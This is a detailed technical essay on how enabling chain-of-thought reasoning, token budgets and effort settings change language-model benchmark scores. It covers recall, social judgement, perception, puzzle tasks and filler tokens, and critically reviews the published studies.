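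DeepSeek-R1-32B's results should not count as evidence about reasoning, because its "non-thinking" setting only stops the reasoning from being recorded. With four examples, the model found the longest string in a list 99.8% of the time in its thinking setting and 43.3% in its non-thinking setting. Unfinished replies could account for part of this gap, since the non-thinking setting had a cap of 2,048 tokens instead of 8,192.

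On simple letter counting, Qwen3.6-27B improved from 98% to 100% with four examples. The test could not show a larger benefit because only two percentage points were left to gain. Longer strings or words that split into more tokens would make a better test.

### Recall of stored facts

Recall needs its own category because the usual "knowledge" benchmarks often don't test it. In the published comparisons that Sprague and colleagues collected, tasks labelled as encyclopedic knowledge usually gave the model documents to consult. A small gain from reasoning on those tasks shows little about whether reasoning helps a model retrieve a fact from its own weights.

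MMLU is closer to a test of recall, and reasoning helped little on most of its questions that don't involve calculation. But MMLU is multiple choice, so a model may recognise the right answer even when it could not have produced it without the options. If reasoning mainly helps a model recall related facts, it may help less when the options already prompt some of that recall.

This could explain why Gekhman and colleagues found a benefit where the older studies didn't. Their scoring over many attempts could also explain it, because a fact that the model produces only once in 50 attempts can count as solved while barely affecting accuracy on a single attempt. Their results therefore don't show how much reasoning will raise a score based on one attempt.

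An evaluator can test whether reasoning first changes a model's recall of facts by asking for single facts without answer options. The evaluator should report both the accuracy of one attempt and the share of questions answered correctly at least once in many attempts. The evaluator also needs to sort the questions by whether the model could derive the answer instead of remembering it. The date of a treaty, for example, is usually hard to derive.

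Scores can also fall on questions that combine recall with another ability. In *Look Light, Think Heavy* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), multimodal models, which take images as well as text, scored 3.3 points lower when they reasoned before answering questions that need both a picture and outside knowledge. The drop may come from misreading the picture, so it isn't evidence that reasoning harms recall.

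### Social judgement

Social judgement covers several abilities, and reasoning appears to affect them differently. *PERSO* (Zamani, Esfahanian and colleagues, 2026) used 200 discussions from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. The model read the original post and one reply, then had to predict the poster's next response by choosing the poster's belief, emotion and intent from four options each. There were 400 questions on each of the three. In a separate task, the model had to pick which of two replies had changed the poster's mind.

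Zamani and colleagues tested three sizes of Qwen3.5 with thinking off and on. Each cell gives the percentage correct with thinking off, then with it on.

| Task | 4 billion parameters | 35 billion | 397 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | 66.0 → 63.5 | 71.75 → 69.75 | 80.5 → 79.0 |
| Emotion | 25.25 → 25.0 | 35.75 → 41.25 | 41.0 → 48.75 |
| Intent | 60.75 → 60.5 | 73.75 → 66.5 | 75.0 → 74.5 |
| More persuasive reply | 64.0 → 66.5 | 75.0 → 73.0 | 76.0 → 73.0 |

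When they reasoned first, the two larger models answered 22 and 31 more emotion questions correctly. The smallest model was guessing in both conditions, so it had no visible ability for reasoning to improve. On belief, the three models answered 10, 8 and 6 fewer questions correctly out of 400. If a tenth of the answers differed between the two conditions, chance could easily produce differences of that size. All three models did worse, but they answered the same questions, so their agreement adds only a little evidence that the loss is real.

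The largest loss in the table is on intent, where the 35-billion model got 29 fewer questions right with thinking on. That drop is unlikely to be chance, but the other two sizes hardly changed, so it may be specific to that model. Scores on belief and intent also had room to rise, so a ceiling effect doesn't explain the losses.

Zamani and colleagues suggest that reasoning helps with emotion because the cues are subtle, and that it adds needless complexity to questions about belief because people state beliefs more openly. The second explanation doesn't fit the task very well, because the model has to predict a belief that the poster expresses in a later message, which the model never sees. Even if the original post states a belief clearly, the model still has to judge whether the reply changed it.

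The emotion scores also depend on uncertain labels. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro decided which options counted as correct after reading the poster's next message. When three people answered a sample of the emotion questions after reading the same message, each pair agreed on only 70% to 75% of them, while agreement on the belief questions was much higher. Some of the gain on emotion could therefore come from better guesses about how Gemini would describe a feeling rather than from a better understanding of the poster.

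The answer format may cause some losses on social questions. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tests reasoning models on theory-of-mind tasks, which involve working out what someone believes, wants or knows. The models often started from the answer options and then argued for one of them. They chose wrong options less often when they had to reach a conclusion before matching it to the options. An evaluator can enforce this order by showing the options only after the model has finished reasoning.

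The same work found that failures went together with longer reasoning. That alone is weak evidence of harm, since models tend to think longer about harder questions. The finding that a limit on thinking tokens reduced the problem is better evidence, because it changes the length of the reasoning on the same questions. (How scores change with reasoning effort is a separate matter.)

### Perception

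Reasoning in text can't recover a detail that the model failed to see in an image, and it may draw the model away from the image. Jin and colleagues tested 14 models without native reasoning on 12 kinds of visual task. They told each model either to answer directly or to think first. These are the average changes they report:

| Task | Change with a chain of thought |
|---|---|
| Counting objects | −4.8 points |
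| Locating a described object | −4.6 |
| Questions that need outside knowledge | −3.3 |
| Science | +2.9 |
| Comparing several images | +4.9 |
| Mathematics | +6.1 |

The gains from reasoning first are on tasks where the model can turn what it sees into words or numbers and then work with those. When it had several images, for example, it usually described each one and reasoned from the descriptions. On visual logic and algorithm puzzles, larger models tended to improve and smaller ones often got worse.

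Format could contribute to the loss on locating objects, since a long reply gives the model more chances to state the position in the wrong form. Format is a less convincing explanation for counting, where the answer is just a number and the loss was slightly larger, and reduced attention to the image is more plausible. In the reasoning models that Jin and colleagues examined, remarks about rechecking the image became rarer as the text went on. One of them, Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking, also gave more weight to its own text and less to the image. These patterns are consistent with reduced attention but don't prove that it caused the errors.

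Jin and colleagues also compared models with versions of them trained to reason. Five open reasoning models improved only slightly overall, while Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking gained 24.7 points on algorithm puzzles. The two models in each comparison have different weights, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. Native reasoning in a current model may not cause the same losses as prompting for steps did in these models.

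Tests of abilities that a robot would need gave similar results. *BEAR* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) divides such tasks into 14 skills, including pointing at a part of an object, planning a path and predicting the next action, and tests 20 models on 4,469 items. Prompting the models to reason step by step had mixed effects, with most gains under 10% and some losses. The best model, GPT-5, scored 52%, compared with 89% for people on a smaller sample, so there was room for larger gains.

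Perception seems to have been the main obstacle. Qi and colleagues attributed 54.8% of GPT-4o's errors to perception and 22.4% to reasoning, with the rest mixed. For example, a model might pick out the wrong object and plan correctly from its position, and further reasoning would build on that mistake. GPT-5's overall score rose by 9.1 points when it could use tools that supplied visual and spatial information, such as the locations of objects. An evaluator who sees no gain from reasoning on a visual task should test whether the model can correctly describe the relevant part of the image.

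### Patterns that are hard to put into words

People sometimes do worse at a task when they have to explain what they are doing. *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a chain of thought also makes models worse at six such tasks from psychology.

Liu and colleagues' most detailed results come from artificial grammars. The model receives 15 strings of letters that follow hidden rules and has to decide whether a new string follows them too. They made 4,400 of these problems from 100 grammars. In half of the problems, they replaced one letter in the new string so that it broke the rules, which means guessing would give 50% accuracy.

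| Model | Direct answer | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.5% | 64.4% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 70.7% | 62.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 68.0% | 62.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 65.9% | 57.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.9% | 67.7% |

The widely quoted loss of 36.3 points is the gap between OpenAI's o1-preview, which always reasons, and GPT-4o answering directly. The 23.1-point loss within GPT-4o is the better estimate of the effect of reasoning, because it compares a model with itself. Reasoning doesn't always cause a loss, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet didn't get worse.

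The losses seem to reflect a real change in how well the models did the task. Direct scores were too low for a ceiling effect to matter, and the losses remained when Liu and colleagues simplified the grammars. A model that answers directly can judge how closely the new string resembles the examples, whereas one that reasons first may write down an incomplete rule and follow it. Hints about better ways to reason helped somewhat but didn't close the gap.

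Models also did worse with reasoning on two other tasks. All six multimodal models that Liu and colleagues tested became worse at recognising a face among similar ones, as people do after describing the face in words. In the other task, models had to learn labels that mostly followed a simple rule but had exceptions. Every model learned them more slowly with reasoning, and the worst affected needed more than four times as many rounds. Explaining the labels probably made the models favour the simple rule, which was wrong for the exceptions.

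On the remaining three tasks, models didn't share the human weakness. Reasoning generally helped them spot contradictory statements, perhaps because they have more knowledge of formal logic than the people in the original experiments. It also helped them weigh many features of a set of choices, where people may run out of working memory. Reasoning made little difference on a question about tilting glasses of water, which people answer better by imagining the movement. So when thinking aloud makes people worse at a task, that is a reason to test whether reasoning makes models worse too, but not enough to predict that it will.

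All of these results come from 2024 models. A current reasoning model could propose several rules for a grammar and check each against all 15 examples, which might remove the loss. This would be harder with faces, because a description in words may leave out the details that distinguish them.

### Predicting the direction of the effect

The table gives the most likely effect of enabling reasoning in a current model with enough tokens to finish. The confidence ratings apply to the direction of the effect, because its size varies too much between models to predict.

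| Type of item | Likely effect | Confidence | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation or logic with several dependent steps | Large gain | High | Whether the model writes its working even with thinking off |
| Calculation with one step | Little change | Moderate | Ceiling in both conditions |
| Commonsense questions with answer options | Little change on average | Moderate for prompted steps, low for native reasoning | Gains and losses on different kinds of question |
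| Counting letters in short words | Small gain or no change | Low | Ceiling; number of tokens per word |
| Recognising palindromes | Gain without examples, possible loss with them | Low, since the switch comes from one model | Effect of examples; errors on true palindromes |
| Recalling a single fact | Gain over many attempts, smaller or no gain on one | Moderate for many attempts, low for one | Answer options; whether the model can derive the fact |
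| Predicting emotion | Gain in larger models | Low to moderate | Reliability of the labels |
| Predicting belief or intent | Little change or a small loss | Low | Number of items; when the model sees the options |
| Locating or counting objects in images | Small loss | Moderate for prompted steps, low for native reasoning | Answer format; accuracy of the model's description |
| Mathematics or science with images | Gain | Moderate | Errors in reading the image |
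| Judging strings by a hidden pattern | Loss | Moderate for models of 2024, low for current ones | Whether the model tests its rules against the examples |
| Recognising faces among similar ones | Loss | Low to moderate | Whether a written description could tell the faces apart |

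## How scores change with the amount of reasoning

The predictions in the table above assume that the model has enough tokens to finish. With fewer tokens, the same model can score very differently. Carlon and colleagues stopped Qwen3-14B's reasoning at several points on 500 MMLU-Pro questions. The model scored 50.4% without reasoning, 60.0% with up to 512 tokens of reasoning, 70.8% with up to 2,048 and 76.6% with up to 8,192. A statement such as "Qwen3-14B gets 71% on MMLU-Pro" therefore means little without the token budget.

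The gain per token also shrinks as the token allowance grows. The first 512 tokens raised scores by 9.6 points, the next 1,536 by 10.8, and the next 6,144 by only 5.8. Letting every run finish added almost nothing.

### Plotting accuracy against tokens used

To draw the whole curve, an evaluator runs every item under several caps, from no reasoning up to a cap that almost no run reaches. Each cap gives one point, which plots accuracy on all items against the average number of tokens the model generated per item, including tokens from hidden reasoning and failed runs. A logarithmic horizontal axis works well because each useful cap is usually double the previous one. The evaluator should also label each point with the share of runs that finished. If accuracy is still rising at the highest cap, the model's best score is unknown.

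The horizontal axis should show tokens used rather than the token cap, because a model can use fewer tokens than the cap allows. In one experiment in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), raising the cap from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens increased average use by only 2.9 tokens and left 99.47% of 1,319 answers unchanged. Plotting these results against the cap would make it look as if the model had used four times as many tokens for no benefit. In another experiment, the lower cap had been cutting answers off. Raising it from 256 to 1,024 tokens corrected 197 of 512 answers and made no correct answers wrong.

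A few very long runs can inflate the average token count, so the median is worth reporting too. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) found that one version of Grok 4.20 produced 870,000 output tokens on an instruction-following test with reasoning off, and 48,000 with it on. The non-reasoning version had probably got stuck in a loop or failed to stop. Assuming that it used few tokens because reasoning was off would have put its score in the wrong place on a plot of scores against tokens.

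On long tasks with tools, scores can keep rising far beyond the usual token budgets. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six models from OpenAI and Anthropic on five benchmarks for the UK's AI Security Institute. They allowed 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt, ten to a thousand times the usual amount. Scores kept rising well beyond the usual budgets on FrontierMath, a set of command-line tasks and a set of expert-knowledge questions. Newer models usually scored higher at large budgets, so a small fixed budget can hide progress between generations.

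In half of the runs behind these curves, the software reported whether each submission was correct, allowed up to 999 submissions and stopped at the first success. On tasks scored right or wrong, curves from these runs can never fall, so they can't show any harm from working longer. McFadyen and colleagues also ran every task without this feedback, which is closer to how most people use a model.

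### Finished answers and forced answers

At any point on the curve, some runs have finished and others have not. After 512 tokens, only 18.2% of Carlon and colleagues' ordinary Qwen3-14B runs had finished with the right answer. When they also forced the unfinished runs to answer, the score was 59.7%. The 18.2% figure applies to a product that shows nothing until the model is done, since 59.7% is possible only if software stops the model and asks for its answer.

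A setting can increase correct completions without improving the reasoning much. The instruction to reason concisely and reach an early answer raised correct completions at 512 tokens by 13.8 points, but raised accuracy with forced answers by only 3.8. The early advantage of lower effort in the gpt-oss models also comes from finishing sooner. At 512 tokens, questions where only the lower-effort run had finished contributed between 3.4 and 15.8 points to that advantage, while questions where neither run had finished contributed between −1.0 and +3.2.

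Anyone who claims that a setting makes reasoning more efficient should compare runs that are either all finished or all still going, though the runs still going tend to be on harder questions.

Early mistakes may be one reason the returns from more reasoning fall. Carlon and colleagues took partial chains of thought that had led Qwen to a wrong answer and let the model continue at length. It reached the right answer in 26.5% to 38.2% of cases, depending on the test and stopping point, but kept its original wrong answer in 35.8% to 55.8%.

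### What effort settings buy

*Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang and Zhai, 2026) gives a clear example of scores rising steeply and then levelling off as reasoning increases. Each problem described a line of people in shuffled statements such as "Amy is in front of Bob", then asked whether the person at one end was in front of the person at the other. An equivalent version of each problem reversed the wording of statements ("Bob is behind Amy") and shuffled them again. GPT-5.4 answered the same prompts at four effort levels.

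| Effort | 4 to 1,024 names, original wording | 4 to 1,024 names, equivalent wording | 2,048 names, original wording | 2,048 names, equivalent wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.1% | 82.6% | 67.0% | 67.5% |
| Low | 97.7% | 96.9% | 64.5% | 53.0% |
| Medium | 99.4% | 98.8% | 85.0% | 61.5% |
| High | 99.9% | 99.4% | 94.0% | 65.0% |

On the problems with up to 1,024 names, raising reasoning effort from none to low used about 1,000 reasoning tokens and added 20.6 percentage points. Raising it from low to high doubled the tokens and added 2.2 points. The second gain looks small because accuracy was already near 100%, but the number of wrong answers fell from about 41 to about 2 out of 1,800.

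With 2,048 names, the model at high effort scored 94.0% on the original wording and 65.0% on the equivalent one. Running out of tokens can't explain the gap, because no answer was cut off and the model used over 15,000 reasoning tokens on each wording. An evaluator who had tested only the original wording would have concluded that the model can nearly solve the task with enough reasoning. Jiang and Zhai also changed how they presented the problems at this size, so the drop from the smaller problems may not come from length alone.

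At this size, the model did worse with low effort than with no effort. With low effort, it used only 910 tokens on average on the equivalent wording and scored 53.0%, close to guessing. It gave the same answer to both wordings 82.5% of the time, which suggests that it often gave a default answer instead of working the problem out.

These failures are weaker evidence about long deductions than the number of names suggests. The question is always about the two people at the ends of the line, each of whom appears in only one statement. If Amy is one of them and her statement puts her in front of someone, she must be at the front. The model could answer correctly by finding and reading one sentence among 2,047, so its errors may be failures of search.

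Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) found in *MemoReason* that accuracy can peak below the highest reasoning effort. They wrote 12 questions about each of 100 Wikipedia introductions, then made versions with invented names, dates and numbers. Most questions require arithmetic, reasoning about dates or some other inference from the text. GPT-OSS-20B was most accurate at medium effort on both the original and altered versions.

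| Effort | Real documents | Fictitious documents |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 90.75% | 87.65% |
| Medium | 94.25% | 89.90% |
| High | 92.67% | 88.31% |

The differences between medium and high effort are small, but their confidence intervals exclude zero. Longer reasoning could be going wrong, or more runs could be hitting an output limit. The share of unfinished runs at each level would help distinguish these explanations. More effort also did not remove the advantage of familiar material. Scores were 3.1 points higher on real documents than on fictitious ones at low effort, and about 4.4 points higher at medium and high effort, though this change in the gap could be chance.

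The choice of effort also affects GPT-OSS-20B's rank. *MemoReason*'s leaderboard uses the low-effort result, which puts the model fourth on fictitious documents. The medium-effort score would have put it third, ahead of Qwen3.5-27B at 88.80%.

Tighidet and colleagues also compared OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, which answers without a trained chain of thought, with OLMo-3-7B-Think. On the reasoning questions, the Think version scored 15.0 points higher with real documents and 12.6 points higher with fictitious ones. Because the two versions have different weights, these gains don't belong on the same curve as the results from the effort settings.

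### When longer reasoning does harm

Testing whether longer reasoning causes errors requires varying the length of reasoning on the same questions. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) did this with tasks built to expose harm from longer reasoning. In one task, a person has an apple and an orange, and the model must say how many fruits they have. The answer is 2, but the question includes an irrelevant remark about the probability that the apple is of a certain variety. Claude models became more distracted by such remarks as they reasoned for longer. OpenAI's reasoning models resisted the distractions better, but when a problem resembled a famous puzzle, they tended to treat it as that puzzle.

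Gema and colleagues also had models predict students' grades from their habits. With more reasoning, some models gave less weight to hours of study, the most useful clue, and more to plausible but less useful ones such as sleep. Giving the models examples with known grades largely corrected this. Because the researchers chose tasks likely to cause problems, their results show how extra reasoning can do harm but not how often it does so in ordinary use.

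The Microsoft study *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (Balachandran, Chen and colleagues, 2025) covered a wider range of tasks, testing nine models on eight kinds of problem, including mathematics, calendar planning and navigation. The benefit of reasoning varied by task and shrank as problems got harder, and using more tokens did not reliably mean higher accuracy. Yet every model improved when a perfect checker picked the best of several attempts, so a model may not have reached its limit when its single-attempt accuracy stops rising with more tokens.

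More reasoning can also fail to improve scores on easy problems. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) tested models on simple operations such as adding, comparing and sorting numbers. Reasoning models wrote many times more tokens than other models and were sometimes less accurate. When a model already knows the answer to a problem like these, a longer chain of reasoning helps little and gives it more chances to make a mistake.

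### When the budget runs out

Truncation lowers scores in a different way. The reasoning may be sound, but it uses up the room for the answer. The formula that Nie and colleagues use for a capped score also gives the point at which reasoning starts to pay. If $A_0$ is the accuracy with reasoning off, the two conditions are equal when the share of finished runs reaches

$$F(b^*) = \frac{A_0 - \alpha_t}{\alpha_c - \alpha_t}.$$

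At a cap of 512 tokens, about 91% of Qwen3-8B's runs on GSM8K would have to finish for reasoning to break even, given the earlier accuracies for finished runs ($\alpha_c$) and truncated runs ($\alpha_t$). Only 37.4% finished. The accuracies change as the cap rises, so the 91% figure is an estimate. Such an estimate is still useful for planning because an evaluator can measure all three quantities in a small pilot.

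The break-even point depends on the task. On five sets of reasoning problems from BIG-Bench Hard, Nie and colleagues found that it ranged from about 512 tokens for true-or-false expressions to more than 2,048 for judgements about causes.

They also argue that a shared token cap lowers larger models' scores more. At 512 tokens with thinking on, Qwen3-8B scored 56.9% on GSM8K, Qwen3.5-9B 15.5% and Qwen3.5-27B 18.4%, although all three scored above 93% with thinking off. But the 8B model belongs to an older generation, and the two Qwen3.5 models scored almost equally badly although one is three times the size of the other. Longer reasoning in the newer generation explains these results better than size does.

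Evidence from a single generation of models suggests the opposite. *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?* (2026) tested models on auction bidding with a cap of 1,024 tokens. On one of the paper's two datasets, 73% of Qwen3-8B's runs hit the cap, compared with 46% of Qwen3-14B's. A model's usual reasoning length seems to predict how much a cap will lower its score better than its size or accuracy does. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) tested six models on mathematics with caps from about 1,000 to 32,000 tokens, and scores tended to fall least for the models that reasoned most briefly without a cap.

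Reporting accuracy only for finished runs hides the effect of truncation. With a budget of 24,000 tokens, Qwen3.5-27B got 100.0% of its finished answers right on Jiang and Zhai's original wording and 99.6% on the equivalent wording. Over all prompts, including those it didn't finish, its accuracy was 87.0% and 79.1%, which is what a user with that budget would get. The higher scores suggest that the model can solve these problems when it finishes, though the problems it finishes are probably easier.

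Su, Purushothaman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Broken Chains* that incomplete reasoning misleads a model. They limited four models to between 10% and 70% of the tokens they normally used. With 50% of its usual tokens, DeepSeek-V3.2 got 53% of AIME problems right when told to answer directly and 17% with a chain of thought. Those percentages match 16 and 5 correct answers out of 30.

This is weak evidence that the partial chains misled the model. Su and colleagues set each cap as a share of the length that condition normally used, so the two conditions did not have equal budgets. They also counted runs with no answer as wrong and did not report them separately. The direct condition probably included some working, because a cap of half the length of a bare three-digit answer would leave almost no room for an answer.

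Carlon and colleagues' experiment tests the idea more directly, because the model always had a chance to answer. Qwen3-14B did better with 512 tokens of often unfinished reasoning than with none. Nie and colleagues also found that a separate token allowance for the answer recovers much of the loss. They tested a method that tries each problem without thinking and thinks only if that attempt doesn't finish, both with and without the separate allowance. On MATH-500, the allowance added 12.2 points with a thinking budget of 2,048 tokens, which cut off 91% of the reasoning chains, and 2.2 points with a budget of 4,096 tokens, which cut off 55%. Partial reasoning seems useful on average, as long as the model still has room to answer.

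### Rankings that change with the limit

Models differ in how much they write, so a token cap can determine which one scores highest. Guedes de Souza and Panisson (2026), in *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them*, tested four open models on GSM8K, MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond under seven caps from 64 to 4,096 tokens, in a total of 56,476 runs. On GSM8K with a 256-token cap, Llama 3.3 70B scored 62% and GPT-OSS 20B scored 49%. With a 4,096-token cap, GPT-OSS scored about 95% and Llama scored 78%.

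Several of the reversals reflect whether models finished within the token limit more than how able they are. The smallest model, Llama 3 8B, led on GPQA at 512 tokens with 21.2%, below the 25% expected from guessing on four-choice questions. On MATH-500 at 4,096 tokens, GPT-OSS came first over all problems, but Qwen3 32B came first on the problems that all four models finished. The score over all problems is the better guide for choosing a model for a product with a 4,096-token limit. To compare the models' mathematical ability, it would be better to raise the limit until Qwen3 finishes too.

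Guedes de Souza and Panisson also report overthinking, citing 1,193 cases in which a model answered correctly under a lower cap and wrongly under a higher one, although both runs finished before reaching their caps. But the cap isn't part of the model's input, so it can't affect a run that never reaches it. They sampled at temperature zero, which should make repeated runs identical, so the changes probably come from noise in how the models were served. Llama 3 8B, which they ran through three providers, accounts for 712 of the cases.

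### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

Output limits were also central to the best-known argument about whether reasoning models reason at all. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) at Apple used four puzzles whose size they could increase step by step:

- **Tower of Hanoi:** move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one.
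- **Checker Jumping:** swap two groups of checkers along a line.
- **River Crossing:** take pairs of actors and agents across a river in a small boat, without leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless their own is there.
- **Blocks World:** rearrange stacks of blocks.

The model had to write out every move, and a simulator checked the list, with any illegal move counting as failure. The main comparisons were Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on versus off, and DeepSeek-R1 versus DeepSeek-V3, which have different weights.

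The models without reasoning did as well as the reasoning models or better on small puzzles, and used fewer tokens. Reasoning helped on medium puzzles. Beyond a certain size, all the models' scores fell to zero. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models began to write less, though they were well below their token limits. Giving them the algorithm for Tower of Hanoi barely helped. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities and that their reasoning has a limit that more tokens don't remove.

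The most widely shared reply was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Alex Lawsen, who listed Claude Opus as first author. Lawsen later explained that he had written it as a joke and that it contained errors, but its main objections deserve an answer. One is that the longest solutions exceed the models' output limits. Tower of Hanoi with $N$ disks takes at least $2^N - 1$ moves, so 15 disks take at least 32,767. At roughly 10 tokens per move, that is over 300,000 tokens, while the limit for Claude and DeepSeek was 64,000. Some models wrote that they would stop listing moves because the list was too long.

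This objection works for the largest puzzles, but it doesn't explain why the models began to fail on smaller ones. A ten-disk puzzle takes 1,023 moves, or about 10,000 tokens, and accuracy had already collapsed at that size. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, 2025) asked for the solution in stages, so the models never had to write the whole list of moves at once. They still had trouble at around eight disks.

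Scoring only whole solutions also explains part of the collapse. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time will complete the 127 moves for seven disks in about 28% of attempts, and the 1,023 moves for ten disks almost never. A small, constant error rate can therefore cause a sudden fall in the score, even if the way the model reasons doesn't change.

Lawsen also pointed out that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. Six or more pairs can't get across in a boat that holds three people, yet the models received zero for failing, so those scores should be excluded. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed with three pairs, a solvable puzzle that takes only 11 moves, and it typically went wrong after about four moves. Neither the output limit nor the unsolvable puzzles can explain that failure.

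When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested models only on solvable versions of River Crossing, the models solved puzzles with more than 100 pairs. Puzzles of that size need a boat that holds at least four people, which makes it possible to get everyone across by repeating a short pattern of crossings. Three pairs with a small boat can be harder than 100 pairs with a larger one, so the number of pairs is a poor measure of difficulty.

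The remaining objection is that the models were tested without tools. Lawsen asked several models for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, and they wrote correct ones in a few thousand tokens. *Thinking Isn't an Illusion* (Song, Yue and Zhang, 2025) gave models a Python interpreter and a place to store notes, and found that reasoning models then beat non-reasoning ones at every level of difficulty. These results show that the models could state a method they could not carry out move by move. But the program for Tower of Hanoi appears in many textbooks, and writing it is a different ability from making a thousand moves without a mistake. Which ability matters depends on whether the model will have tools when it is used.

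The finding that holds up is narrower than the paper's title suggests. Reasoning models of early 2025 could not reliably carry out long sequences of exact steps in text, even when they had the algorithm and enough room to write out the steps, and they also failed on at least one short puzzle. Reasoning clearly helped on medium-sized puzzles, so the experiments don't show that it was an illusion. The exact puzzle sizes at which those models failed are also a poor guide to how current models perform.

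### Three rules for a fair comparison

The dispute would have been easier to settle if both sides had agreed on what to hold equal. An evaluator can use the same number of tokens for two conditions, spend the same amount of money on each, or run each with its best settings.

*Equal tokens* is the right rule for comparing ways of using the same model, such as one long chain of thought against several short attempts, because each token takes the same computation and covers the same amount of text. The evaluator should compare whole curves of score against tokens, since which method scores higher can depend on the budget. The rule is much less meaningful across model families, because each family splits text into tokens in its own way, and a token from a large model takes more computation than one from a small model.

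Comparing models at *equal cost* suits someone who has to choose a system. Suppose model A costs 2 dollars per million output tokens and model B costs 10. If B uses 1,000 tokens per question, that costs one cent, which would buy 5,000 tokens from A. Comparing them at equal tokens would limit A to a fifth of the tokens the buyer could afford. The full cost also includes input tokens, hidden reasoning and repeated attempts. Because prices change, evaluators should publish the date and token counts with their results to let others recalculate. If time is the scarce resource, they should compare models at equal time instead.

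*Each at its best* is the rule for finding out what a model can do at all, for example whether it has a dangerous ability. The evaluator raises the budget until the score levels off, and uses separate items to choose the effort setting. The best setting is not always the highest, as GPT-OSS-20B's results on *MemoReason* show. If a model is still improving when the money for testing runs out, its score is only a lower bound on its ability. McFadyen and colleagues therefore recommend comparing generations of models over a wide range of matched budgets, which also shows whether a newer model is better at every budget or only at larger ones.

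## Whether extra tokens help when they carry no written steps

When a model writes "tungsten is 74, carbon is 6" before adding the two atomic numbers, it gets useful text to read back and about ten more token positions to compute in. A chain of thought therefore differs from a direct answer in both ways. *Filler tokens*, such as a row of dots or the numbers from 1 to 100, add the positions without the useful text. The same filler follows every question, so it gives no information about the answer to any of them.

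### Separating space from content

The basic design has three conditions. The model answers the tungsten question at once, after 20 dots, or after about 20 tokens of working. If $D$, $F$ and $S$ are the accuracies with a direct answer, with filler and with written steps, then

$$S - D = (F - D) + (S - F).$$

$F - D$ measures the effect of extra positions without content. $S - F$ measures what the content adds, including the results that the model reads back and any help the text gives with recall. These differences separate the two effects best when the filler and the working are about equally long.

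In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (Greenblatt, 2025), Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.2% on 907 mostly easy competition problems when it answered directly, 51.0% after filler that counted from 1 to 300, and 90.6% with 12,000 reasoning tokens. Filler thus added 5.8 points, compared with 45.4 for reasoning. The filler was much shorter than the reasoning, but longer filler would probably not have closed the gap, since counting to 3,000 gave only 50.2%.

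A gain from filler doesn't prove that the network used the extra positions to work on the question, because filler also shifts the positions of other tokens and changes how the model spreads its attention. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, found a gain on multiplication problems that persisted when they blocked the filler positions from reading any earlier text. Those positions could not have computed anything about the question, so the gain must have had another cause.

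### Early failures and trained filler

Most models tested with filler in 2023 did not benefit from it. Lanham and colleagues replaced chains of thought with periods and saw no improvement over direct answers. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) summarizes evidence from the time that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did equally well with and without filler on common question-answering and mathematics tests.

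Pfau and colleagues also trained small transformers that did learn to use filler tokens, so the earlier failures did not reflect a limit of the architecture. According to *Reading Between the Dots*, this worked only when the training included chains of thought for the same task, with steps that could run in parallel. Goyal and colleagues instead added a *pause token* to the training text. Models improved on a range of benchmarks when they were trained with pause tokens from the start, but results were mixed when the tokens appeared only in fine-tuning. Neither result shows whether an ordinary model will benefit from a row of dots.

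Training can't remove every limit on what filler can do, because filler adds parallel computation but no sequential steps. One example is parity, the problem of deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s has an odd number of 1s. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) proves that an idealised type of transformer can solve parity by writing out a chain of steps about as long as the input. With only dots as filler, the chain would have to grow faster than any polynomial in the input's length.

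### Filler in small models without special training

Jang, Yang and Augenstein (2025), in *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time*, tested ordinary models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. They tried six kinds of filler, including spaces, periods and line breaks, in amounts from 16 to 8,192 tokens, with no worked examples in the prompt. The largest gain was 12.4 points, for SmolLM2, the smallest model. These are the MMLU scores with spaces as filler:

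| Model | No filler | 64 spaces | 256 spaces | 2,048 spaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 40.6% | 43.9% | 43.7% | Not reported |
| Gemma 3 4B | 60.0% | 57.0% | 57.8% | Not reported |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.0% | 67.0% | 67.1% | 32.5% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 78.7% | 78.2% | 77.6% | 78.2% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 82.5% | 82.7% | 82.6% | 45.9% |

Jang and colleagues conclude that smaller models benefit most because the extra positions make up for their limited capacity. The table only partly supports this, since Gemma, the second-smallest model, did worse with spaces. The 12.4-point gain is also the best result from many combinations of filler type and length. Chance alone is unlikely to explain a gain that large, but it could come from something other than extra computation. The researchers scored each question by comparing the probabilities of the answer letters, so if SmolLM2 tends to favour one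 letter, filler could raise its score just by weakening that bias. Counting how often the model chooses each letter with and without filler would test this.

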